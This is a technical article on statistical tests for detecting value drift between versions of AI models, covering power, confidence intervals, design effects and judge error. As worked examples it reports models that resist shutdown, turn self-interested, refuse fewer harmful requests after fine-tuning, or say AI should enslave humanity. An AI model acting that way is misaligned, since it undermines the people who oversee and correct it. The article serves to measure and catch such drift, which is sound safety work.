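# Statistical Change-Detection Methods for AI Value Drift

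## What a test for value drift compares

Value drift is a lasting change, between versions of an AI model, in how the model behaves when a value is at stake. A model that used to admit its mistakes might start to cover them up, or one that accepted being switched off might start to argue against it. Developers often revise language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), sometimes without changing the product's name, and a revision meant for one purpose can also change unrelated behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in the preprint *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a case in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then said, in reply to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity.

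Few changes are that obvious. Kaplan also imagines a study in which the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, and asks whether the change is real. Language models answer partly at random, so the same model, asked the same questions on two days, will usually produce different rates. Change-detection statistics help us judge how large the gap between two sets of answers must be before we attribute it to a change in the model rather than to chance.

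### From a value to a column of numbers

An item is a question that a tester writes to reveal a particular value. To test acceptance of human oversight, for example, the tester might tell the model that its operator plans to shut it down halfway through a task, and ask what it would do. Each recorded answer is one sample. Because the model generates its answers partly at random, the tester collects several samples per item, each in a new conversation.

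A judge, usually another language model with written instructions, then scores each answer. In Kaplan's test of oversight, the judge sorted replies by whether the model accepted being stopped or modified, accepted with conditions, or refused, and only unconditional acceptance counted as aligned. Other judges give a grade from 1 to 7, or a probability. Someone has to decide what counts as aligned, and later calculations can't correct a bad decision.

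The scores for one version of a model form a distribution. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this as the distribution of scores between 0 and 1 induced by a model, a set of prompts and a scoring function. It treats a change in behaviour as a difference between two such distributions. Most people look at the average, which can hide how failures are spread across items. A version that gives the aligned answer 90% of the time on every item has the same average as a version that always gives it on 27 items out of 30 and never on the other three. An operator might reasonably worry more about the second version.

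For example, a developer might update an assistant every week and test each version on 12 value dimensions, which are separately scored dispositions such as honesty or acceptance of oversight. Each dimension has 30 items, and the developer samples five answers to each item, for a total of 360 items and 1,800 answers a week. The developer compares later versions with the reference version, which is the one that passed the original safety review.

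Twelve separate scores are more work than one overall score, but they can show shifts that don't appear in the overall score. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions, Kaplan deliberately gave a model harmful training and saw clear shifts in two dimensions, while the overall score did not change.

### Values that moved during training

In the preprint *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of measurement to models during post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They tested copies of each model saved at intervals to find out when its values form.

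Their items were 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, with 50 questions per topic. Each saved copy of the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o judged each answer, estimating the probabilities that it supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The team averaged these probabilities over answers and then over questions, so a model's "value" on immigration is three numbers that sum to one. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

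From these numbers they computed two quantities. Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of a training phase minus its probability at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the phase's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. (A confidence interval is a margin of uncertainty around an estimate; the worked example below shows how to compute one.)

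The clearest change came early, during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example conversations. After a small Llama 3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, meaning that most of the change happened in the first tenth of training. When the same starting model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, the probability of a neutral stance rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive stance rose by 0.15.

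That is good evidence that ordinary training data can move a model's expressed stance a long way without anyone intending it. The meaning of the +0.38 is less clear. In a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations that the team checked, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussion. The model may therefore have largely learned to decline the question, which some people would call a change in values and others a change in conversational style.

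The two metrics also need error bars before anyone can interpret the smaller entries. In one experiment the probability of support fell by 0.01 on both abortion and the death penalty, yet the drift times were 0.34 and 1.00. When a curve is nearly flat, its highest or lowest point can fall almost anywhere, so the drift time mostly reflects noise. Larger entries need a standard for what counts as minimal drift. Bhatia and colleagues describe a later phase of training, on standard sets of human preferences, as causing minimal drift, although under one training method the probability of support for climate action rose by 0.27.

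### One dimension, one week

Statistical testing provides the terms for comparing two versions of a model. Suppose that, on questions about accepting oversight, the reference version gave the aligned answer 135 times out of 150 (90%) and this week's version gave it 129 times out of 150 (86%).

The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same underlying rate and the gap arose from chance in sampling. The alternative hypothesis is that the rates differ. Declaring drift in an unchanged model is a false alarm, and passing a model that has drifted is a miss. The effect size is the observed change, a drop of 4 percentage points.

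How much could luck contribute? For each of the 30 items, the developer subtracts the reference version's average score from the new version's. The mean of these 30 differences is −4 points. Say their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter, is 16.4 points. The standard error of the mean is then

16.4 / √30 ≈ 3 points,

which is roughly how far the estimate would typically land from the truth if the developer repeated the whole exercise. The divisor comes from the 30 items and not from the 150 answers, because five answers to one item share whatever is peculiar about that item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the reasoning: the items stand in for a much larger population of questions that the tester might have asked, and each item is one draw from it.

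A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −9.9 to +1.9 points. The drift sizes in this range, including zero, fit the data reasonably well. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if the procedure is used many times and its assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

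The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. A gap of 4 points is 1.33 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.18. The significance level is the cut-off for the p-value, usually 5%, which the developer fixes before seeing any data. It sets the rate of false alarms for a single test on an unchanged model. Since 0.18 is above 0.05, there is no alarm.

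The p-value of 0.18 assumes the null hypothesis that the model is unchanged, so it cannot be the probability that this hypothesis is true. The test has not shown that the model is unchanged either, because the interval still includes a fall of 9 points. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings like these are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

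When a test is silent, the developer needs to know its power, the probability that it detects a drift of a stated size. With a standard error of 3 points, a true fall of 4 points sets off the alarm only about 27% of the time. Kaplan uses the rule that the smallest drift a test detects with 80% power equals 2.8 standard errors, which is 8.4 points here. The weekly check on oversight would catch most large changes but miss nearly three out of four 4-point falls like the one in the example.

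### Twelve dimensions, fifty-two weeks

A developer who looks at a chart of the twelve scores without running a test will see movement every week, even if the model has not changed. If each dimension has a standard error of 3 points and the dimensions vary independently, the largest of the twelve gaps will be 5.7 points or more in half of all weeks, with no change in the model. Anyone who looks for the biggest move will probably come up with an explanation for it, even when it is only noise.

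Kaplan measured this kind of scatter with a null comparison, in which both sets of answers come from the same unchanged model. Across 40 model configurations, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points on a test of self-interested behaviour. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40, which is the 5% expected when the model has not changed.

If the twelve weekly tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that none produces a false alarm on an unchanged model is 0.95¹², or 54%. The chance of at least one false alarm each week is therefore 46%. Over a year the developer runs 12 × 52 = 624 tests and can expect about 31 false alarms, 5% of the total, even if the model never changes.

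The 46% figure assumes the tests are independent, which is doubtful, since one update may push honesty and acceptance of oversight in the same direction and one quirk of the judge may affect several scores. If the twelve tests always rose and fell together, the weekly chance of a false alarm would drop to 5%. The expected number over the year would still be 31, because averages add up whether or not the tests are related, but the false alarms would arrive in clumps. A developer who gets that many will stop investigating them well before the year ends. Corrections for multiple tests reduce the number by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but they also somewhat reduce the tests' power to detect real drift.

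### Three tasks that need different methods

The calculation for oversight applies when a developer wants to compare two versions once, perhaps to decide whether to release a candidate. The developer chooses the items, the number of answers and the significance level beforehand, and runs the test only after collecting all the answers. Under those conditions, a test at the 5% significance level reports a difference about 5% of the time when the versions don't differ.

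Checking every new version against a reference is a different task because the developer repeats the test each week, and any result can trigger an alarm. Richter and colleagues describe two settings for it. In the first, a company keeps fine-tuning a model that has passed its safety tests and wants to detect drastic side effects. In the second, a regulator has certified a model and wants to know whether the version now on the market still behaves the same way. Their null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most a tolerance ε, so it can allow some change. The company can set ε generously, while the regulator may set it at zero. They also warn that naive repeated testing raises the rate of false alarms, so this task requires methods that stay valid under repeated inspection.

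Keeping the reference fixed also makes slow drift easier to detect. Suppose acceptance of oversight falls by one point a week. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one has about a 6% chance of an alarm in any given week, barely above the 5% chance when nothing has changed. The gap from a fixed reference reaches 9 points by the ninth week, and the same test would detect it about 85% of the time.

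Providers sometimes alter a model without announcing it, and outsiders who use the model over the internet may not know. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT handles delusional and emotionally charged conversations, reports that behaviour changed dramatically between mid-August and early October tests through the same interface. Without an announced update to test, a monitor has to watch a stream of scores for a change at an unknown time. In the simplest version, which Xie (2026) describes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, scores follow one distribution before the change and another afterwards, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a running statistic crosses a threshold.

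A monitor that runs for long enough will usually raise a false alarm, so a single significance level is the wrong way to rate it. Statisticians instead measure how long it runs on average before the first false alarm (the average run length) and how many observations pass between a real change and the alarm (the detection delay). The developer's weekly routine does badly on the first measure. If it tests one dimension with fresh answers from both versions each week, an unchanged model triggers its first false alarm after 20 weeks on average. With twelve independent dimensions, the average falls to about two weeks. A higher threshold makes false alarms less frequent but increases the detection delay.

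It is also hard to tell when a change happened. The ChatGPT audit compared results from mid-August with results from early October, and a difference between them could equally have come from a change in the last week of August or the last week of September.

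## Setting up a comparison that can be trusted

The null hypothesis of the oversight test in the worked example was "no change at all". Statisticians call this a point null because it specifies a single value, zero. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a preprint on detecting changes to a model behind an online service, tests a null of this kind. Its method queries the model at the lowest temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. At that temperature, the model picks evenly among the next words that tie for most probable. The null hypothesis is that the old and new versions have the same set of tied words, so a word that appears from only one version is evidence of a change.

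With a point null, the tester doesn't have to decide how much change is acceptable. That suits someone who only wants to know whether a provider has swapped the model. It works less well for a weekly update, which alters the model's parameters and will almost certainly change some probability. The null is then false, and whether the test rejects it depends mostly on how much data there is. With 30,000 oversight items instead of 30, the standard error in the worked example would shrink from 3 points to about 0.1, and a fall of 0.3 points would set off the alarm.

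The alternative is a tolerance null, which allows a change up to a stated size. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) scores each prompt +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. Its null hypotheses about the average score use a tolerance δ. For a value test, δ might be 5 percentage points.

A tolerance can put the burden of proof on either side. If the null hypothesis is that the change is at most 5 points, as in the test by Richter and colleagues, the model counts as unchanged until the data show otherwise. If the null hypothesis is that the change is at least 5 points, the model counts as changed until the data show otherwise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, takes the second approach to ask whether cheaper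 ways of running a model make its answers worse. That preprint declares two versions equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies wholly within 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. (The interval is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

The oversight example fails both tests. Its 90% interval runs from −8.9 to +0.9 points, so the developer can't show either that acceptance fell by more than 5 points or that it stayed within 5 points. With a standard error of 3 points, a 90% interval is almost 10 points wide, so it fits inside a tolerance of ±5 only if the observed change is almost exactly zero. To clear a version for release, the developer needs to show that the change is within tolerance, which takes a more precise study.

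Choosing the tolerance is a judgment about values, and the developer should make it before seeing results. A tolerance of 5 points on oversight means accepting up to five more answers in every hundred in which the model resists being stopped. The same tolerance might be reasonable for a taste in humour. Kaplan fixed the 0.3-point bound in advance. In the later study of value drift, Kaplan uses ±5 points as a reference but acknowledges not having fixed that bound before the measurements, which somewhat weakens the study's claims of "no drift".

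### A study with drift of known size

That later study is a useful example because Kaplan created the drift deliberately, and so knew which versions should differ. The study used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which are small enough to run on one rented graphics card. Kaplan fine-tuned each model (gave it further training) on 6,000 medical questions. One set of answers gave correct advice, a matching set gave subtly harmful advice, and Kaplan mixed the two in known proportions. The share of harmful answers took eleven values for Qwen, from 0% to 100%, and four for Llama. The questions, the number of examples and the amount of training stayed the same throughout.

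The test used three sets of prompts, none related to medicine. The first had 30 items on whether the model would turn down resources or influence that its task didn't require, and the second had 30 on whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Another model wrote six wordings of each of these items, and Kaplan reviewed them. The third set had 35 plainly harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in one wording each. Every version of each model answered every prompt twice, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged the answers.

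A null result is weak evidence if the test has never detected a change known to be there. The fully harmful training set was the most likely to produce drift, and it did. When Qwen was allowed to reason before answering, its aligned rate on self-interest was 12 points lower after training on this set than after training on correct advice, with a 95% interval of 8 to 17 points.

### Which version to compare with

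The 12-point figure compares two fine-tuned models, one trained with bad advice and one trained only on correct advice. The second is a matched control because its training was otherwise the same. If Kaplan had compared the harmful model with the original Qwen instead, the result would have mixed the effect of bad advice with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The choice of baseline matters most for harmful requests. The original Qwen refused 87% of them, the version trained on correct advice (the matched control) refused 79%, and the version trained on harmful advice refused 62%. Training on harmful advice lowered refusals by 25 points relative to the original, but by only 16 relative to the matched control. The other 9 points came with harmless training, although a gap that small on 35 questions is within sampling noise. On Llama, training on correct medical advice alone cut refusals by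 19 points. Kaplan labels these observations exploratory because the comparisons were not planned, but they agree with earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

The right reference depends on what the developer wants to know. The weekly check should compare the updated assistant with the version that passed the safety review, because users experience the whole 25-point fall, even if some of it came from benign data. The matched control becomes useful after an alarm, when the developer wants to know whether a particular batch of data caused the problem.

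It is also expensive, because the developer has to train a second model, and outsiders who can only query the finished product can't do it at all. Even a careful match may be imperfect. For a second experiment, on financial advice, only the risky answers were publicly available, so Kaplan had another model write prudent ones of similar length and tone. Differences in style may have remained and could account for part of the measured effect.

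### Pairing the versions and counting the items

Both versions should answer the same items. Some items lead almost any model to resist being switched off, and a version that happens to get more of them will look worse even if the two versions behave alike. Subtracting the scores item by item, as in the worked example, removes the part of an item's difficulty that both versions share.

For two versions A and B, the variance of the difference on an item is

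Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, the last term, measures how much the two versions tend to score high or low on the same items. In the oversight example, suppose each version's item averages have a standard deviation of 20 points and the correlation between the versions is about two-thirds. Using a separate list of 30 items for each version would give a standard error of 5.2 points. Using the same 30 items for both reduces it to the 3 points used earlier, with no extra answers.

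Pairing can't remove the randomness in the answers themselves. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers to each question helps a good deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05 without pairing or averaging. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from questions with right and wrong answers, so the gain could differ in tests of values.

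Each item is still one independent unit, however many wordings and repeated answers it has. Kaplan has 360 answers per version on self-interest (30 items, six wordings, two samples) but treats them as 30 units. To compute a confidence interval, a program draws 30 items at random from the list, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers to each item together, and recalculates the drift. It repeats both steps 10,000 times and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

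The design effect measures what would go wrong if someone treated the answers as independent. It is the factor by which correlation among answers multiplies the variance, and for items of equal size it is roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same item. In a paired comparison the scores are differences between versions. Kaplan found design effects of up to 3, which makes 360 answers worth about 120 independent ones. With 12 answers per item, it takes a correlation of only 0.18 to do this. The effect can be much larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is a design effect of about 9.

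In Kaplan's six comparisons the design effect also rose with the size of the drift, from 0.9 where the versions differed by about 1 point to 3.0 where they differed by 43, plausibly because real drift affects some items more than others and all the wordings of an affected item move together. If so, a developer who estimates the design effect from an unchanged model will underestimate it for a model that has drifted.

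A common mistake is to run the same items several times and report only the variation between runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on 89 computing tasks, publishes intervals of this kind. Messing (2026) reanalysed its leaderboard of 17 models in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The published intervals separated four pairs of neighbouring models, but no neighbouring pair was separate after Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and the software through which the models worked. Intervals based on reruns alone are justified only when the particular items tested are all that matters. That might be true of a fixed list of shutdown commands that an assistant must always obey, but it isn't true of 30 items meant to represent oversight in general.

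### Testing the test on an unchanged model

Before comparing two versions of a model, a developer can run a null comparison, which measures how often answers change between two runs of the same version. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early published example. It put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, and 27% of the opinions changed between versions. Across two runs of the same version, answers differed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so chance alone doesn't explain the 27%. The paper gives no repeat-run figures for GPT-4, whose response rate on the same survey fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, but a baseline is hardly necessary for a drop that large.

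Those low rates of self-disagreement are partly due to the temperature of 0.1, which keeps answers stable. At a temperature of 0.7, Kaplan found that an unmodified model agreed with itself about success or failure on only 31 of 40 difficult mathematics and programming problems. Someone who saw two versions disagree on 22% of such problems might easily think that the model had changed. Even at temperature zero, the same model's text diverged on two machines after a few hundred tokens because the machines added numbers in a different order, so identical text is a poor standard for deciding that a model is unchanged.

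A null comparison uses two sets of answers from the same distribution, so their labels are interchangeable and the true difference is exactly zero. This holds even if the judge is flawed, since a harsh judge is equally harsh to both sets. If the test works properly, any gap between the sets is noise, and the typical size of the gap shows how much noise the real comparison will contain. A gap too large to be noise points to a fault in the test.

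In Kaplan's drift study, 2 of the 40 intervals on self-interest excluded zero, which is consistent with an error rate of 5%. But a test with a true error rate of 10% would produce two or fewer about 22% of the time, so 40 comparisons can't rule that rate out. The other two sets of questions strengthen the evidence. One interval out of 40 excluded zero on oversight and none did on harmful requests, for a total of 3 in 120. If the comparisons are independent, a test with a 10% error rate would produce three or fewer only about once in 600 attempts.

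A null comparison covers only the kinds of variation it includes. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different server instances (separate rented machines running the same software), its readings differed by up to about 3 points. One 2.8-point gap had an interval that excluded zero, though the gap almost vanished after Kaplan set aside replies that took no clear position. Some fine-tuned versions ran on a different instance from their reference, so Kaplan warns against reading gaps of that size as drift in those comparisons.

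The weekly assistant has the same problem if the developer saves the reference version's answers in January and compares them with answers collected in June. By then the servers, the software and perhaps the instructions wrapped around each question may have changed. Running the reference again each week alongside the new version is safer. This doubles the number of answers from 1,800 to 3,600, but without it the developer may be unable to tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the setup around it.

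### Where the noise comes from

Null comparisons also help separate the sources of noise. Scoring the same answers twice measures the variance due to the judge. Comparing two sets of answers from one model measures the variance due to the judge and the model's randomness together, so subtracting the first from the second leaves the model's share. Any further variance in a comparison between versions reflects real differences that vary from item to item.

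In Kaplan's drift study, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance and the models' randomness for 73% to 96%. The judge repeated its label 98.5% of the time when given the same 600 answers again. A more consistent judge would therefore have improved precision very little, and adding questions would have been a better use of effort.

Messing seems to have found the opposite. In ratings of 141 answers from a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and the judges' disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 17%. Standard errors that ignored such variation were 53% to 70% too small in Messing's safety and political examples. Collecting more data made the intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around one judge's results. In a simulation with 2,000 comparisons between chatbots, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording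 contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

The two findings are compatible because Kaplan measured how often a single judge gives inconsistent verdicts, while Messing measured how often judges disagree with each other. A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be much stricter than other judges. This difference in strictness matters a great deal when reporting that a model is 90% aligned, but less when reporting that the figure has fallen by 4 points, provided the same judge scored both versions and was equally strict with each.

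### When a judge's errors cancel

Suppose the judge marks a truly aligned answer as aligned with probability a, and a misaligned answer as aligned with probability b. If a share p of the answers really is aligned, the reported rate is

b + (a − b)p.

Subtracting one version's reported rate from the other's cancels the standalone b term and leaves (a − b) times the true drift. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.15, a true fall of 10 points is measured as 8. An unchanged model still shows no change on average, which is why Kaplan argues that a judge for drift need not be more capable than the model it scores. But the judge's errors do shrink the measured drift. When Kaplan tested the judge on medical advice of known quality, it passed all the correct answers and caught 77% of the harmful ones. If the same rates hold for the models' own answers, a version whose answers it scored as harmful 54% of the time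 actually gave harmful answers about 70% of the time.

All this assumes that a and b are the same for both versions, and an update that changes a model's style can change them. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's answers to 50 programming problems straight to an automatic checker. The share that passed fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the checker couldn't run. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70%. The checker was the same throughout, and taken at face value its scores would have turned an improvement into a collapse. (Ignoring an instruction to send only code is a real change too, but a different one.)

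Something similar, though much smaller, happened in Kaplan's drift study. In one comparison, the judge scored Qwen as 5 points more aligned on self-interest after training on correct advice, with an interval that just excluded zero. A second judge, which graded answers from 1 to 7, scored Qwen slightly lower after training than before. In some replies Qwen had misread the question, for instance by answering as if it were about the user, and the first judge had assigned these replies to one of its categories anyway. Without them, the gain was 2.5 points and the interval included zero.

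A null comparison can't expose this fault. Both of its samples come from the same version and share the same style, so the judge's errors cancel even if they wouldn't cancel between versions. A matched control helps if its harmless training changes the style in the same way. The judge may also favour models from its own family. Kaplan describes the judge as coming from a different family from both tested models, but it is a larger Llama and one of the tested models is a small Llama. Any such bias should mostly cancel when both versions are Llamas, unless fine-tuning makes one version's style less like the judge's.

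The developer of the weekly assistant can guard against some of this by saving every answer and hiding from the judge which version wrote it. If the judge is an online model, it may change too, but the developer can rescore both versions' saved answers with the same judge in the same week. A second judge from another company can rescore a sample. If the two judges disagree about the direction of a change, someone should read the answers.

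## Deciding how many items and samples are needed

With 30 items and five samples per item, the weekly check on oversight has about a 27% chance of detecting a 4-point fall. A developer can improve those odds by writing more items or sampling more answers per item. Miller's guide to error bars gives a formula for how many items and samples are needed to detect a given drift.

### The formula, term by term

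A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the estimated drift is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true drift is δ. The estimates scatter around δ, half above it and half below, so if δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors the alarm would sound only half the time. About 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For the alarm to sound 80% of the time, δ therefore has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

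δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error.

This is the source of Kaplan's factor of 2.8.

Two kinds of variation make up the standard error. Each item has its own true drift, which is the difference between the two versions' long-run aligned rates on that item. Miller writes ω² for the variance of these true drifts across items. Each version also answers partly at random. If σ_A² is the average variance of version A's answers to a single item, then averaging K_A samples per item reduces it to σ_A²/K_A, and the same holds for version B. Averaging over n items divides the total by n, so

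standard error² = (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n.

Substituting this into the first equation and solving for n gives the number of items needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

The first factor is about 7.85. Because δ is squared, detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many items. Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable drift of a design:

δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n].

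The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the conventional choice. Kaplan points out that someone who worries more about passing an unsafe model than about false alarms would choose a higher power. Compared with 80% power, 90% requires about a third more items and 95% about two-thirds more. Correcting for tests on twelve dimensions raises the 1.96, which also increases the number of items needed.

### Why more samples stop helping

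Miller illustrates the second formula with 198 items, an answer variance of 1/6 for each model and an ω² of 1/9. The minimum detectable drift is 13.3 points with one sample per item and 7.6 with ten. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5, apparently from truncating instead of rounding.) Even with unlimited samples it would be 6.6 points, because additional samples reduce the two answer terms but not ω²/n. They make the estimate of drift on these 198 items more precise, but don't reduce the uncertainty about how much the drift would differ on another 198 items the tester could have written.

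The value of 1/9 for ω² is an error, though. Miller assumes that each model's item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12, and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Under those assumptions, ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. The two minimums should then be 12.9 and 6.8 points, with a floor of 5.7. The same error affects Miller's suggestion that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, which is based on needing 969 to detect a 3-point difference, when the correct number is 727. Neither correction changes the general lesson.

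For the weekly assistant, take a dimension noisier than oversight, say honesty, with an aligned rate of about 85%. Suppose ω² is 0.01, so that the true drift on a typical item differs from the average by about 10 points, and the answer variance is 0.10 for each version. The formula gives these minimums:

| Items | Samples per item | Answers per version | Minimum detectable drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
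| 30 | 4 | 120 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 6.3 |
| 120 | 4 | 480 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 16 | 480 | 7.7 |
| 480 | 1 | 480 | 5.9 |
| 30 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.1 |

A developer with 30 items and 4 samples per item can halve the minimum detectable change by writing four times as many items, which requires 480 answers per version, or by taking ten times as many samples per item, which requires 1,200.

If items cost nothing, the best design for a fixed number of answers is one answer per item, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows for a similar problem. The advantage over four samples per item is small here (5.9 points against 6.3), and good items do cost something, since someone has to write and review them. Let c be the cost of writing one item divided by the cost of collecting and scoring one answer from each version. The number of samples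 per item that gives the most precision for the money is

K = √[c × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / ω²].

For honesty, the best number of samples per item is √(20c), where c is the cost of an item relative to a pair of answers. If an item costs as much as 50 pairs, a one-off comparison should use about 32 samples per item. A weekly check reuses the same items for a year but needs new answers every week, so c falls to about 1 and the best number is 4 or 5. The developer's current five samples are about right, but the design needs more items.

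Published results seem to conflict over whether repeated samples are worth collecting. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in the average score. A design that asked each question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one planned from the measured variances. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. By contrast, Wang used 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same model, and found that the choice of tasks added only about a sixth as much noise as the answers did. Averaging 36 answers per task would let a tester detect differences about a quarter as large as one answer per task would.

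The difference comes mostly from pairing. Messing was estimating average scores, so all the variation in question difficulty adds to the variance of the estimate. Most of that variation cancels in a paired comparison of two closely related versions. A weekly update is much closer to Wang's case, so several samples per item are worth taking, at least until the answer terms fall below ω².

### Rewordings are not new items

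A developer short of items might have a model reword the existing 30. It is cheap, but it doesn't increase n, which counts items.

Qiu (2026), in the preprint *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that produces many variants of each question from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates kept the same width, so with 10 templates the 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Two variants of one template had a correlation of about 0.74, so going from 5 to 10 variants per template lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

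Drift measurements should be less affected, again because of pairing. Even Kaplan's largest design effect implied a correlation of only 0.18. But the formula for one-off studies is easy to misuse in the same way. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated that distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 57% would require 796 observations per condition. The calculation assumed independent observations, and the study treated it as approximate and used 1,000 different prompts. If the 796 answers instead came from asking 80 prompts about ten times each, a correlation of 0.5 within prompts would give a design effect of 5.5, and the answers would provide only as much information as about 145 independent ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to base power calculations on the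 number of clusters, not the raw number of responses.

Rewording an item is still better than repeating the same wording. If the drift also varies between wordings of an item, with variance τ², then W wordings add τ²/W to the bracket in the formula. Asking six wordings once each takes as many queries as asking one wording six times, but it averages out the effect of wording as well as the randomness in the answers. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) used simulations to compare eight ways of dividing a fixed number of queries among simulated survey respondents, wordings and repeats. Using nearly all the queries for different wordings gave the most power in almost every setting. The study concerns surveys with set questions, so it supports adding wordings rather than repeats, but not adding wordings rather than new items.

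### Models near the top of the scale

A yes-or-no answer with probability p of being aligned has variance p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at 50%, 0.13 at 85% and 0.05 at 95%, so a model that nearly always gives the aligned answer produces less noise. Kaplan's study, with 30 or 35 items per test, shows the effect across three setups. The entries are minimum detectable drifts in points, each from two comparisons in which the model drifted little or not at all:

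| Setup | Aligned rate on self-interest | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | about 95% | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | about 63% | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point drift in self-interest on the two noisier setups would take 50 to 140 items. The square rule gives the same upper figure, since 30 × (10.8/5)² ≈ 140. For harmful requests, it gives roughly 170 to 760 questions. A safety team that runs 35 such requests and sees no significant change can rule out only a large drift.

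The small numbers in the top row can mislead, because a point is worth more near the ceiling. Suppose an update cuts the odds of an aligned answer to a third. A model at 50% falls to 25%, a drop of 25 points. A model at 95% falls to 86%, and one at 99% falls only to 97%. The noise shrinks too, but not fast enough to make up for the smaller drop. If we ignore variation between items, detecting this same change takes about 3 times as many answers at 95% as at 50%, and about 15 times as many at 99%. (Rates of violation below 1% need methods of their own.)

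It makes sense to include some items on which the reference version is aligned only 70% or 80% of the time, provided that the right answer is beyond dispute. Items that every version passes every time increase n, but they reveal only large changes.

### Getting the variances from a pilot

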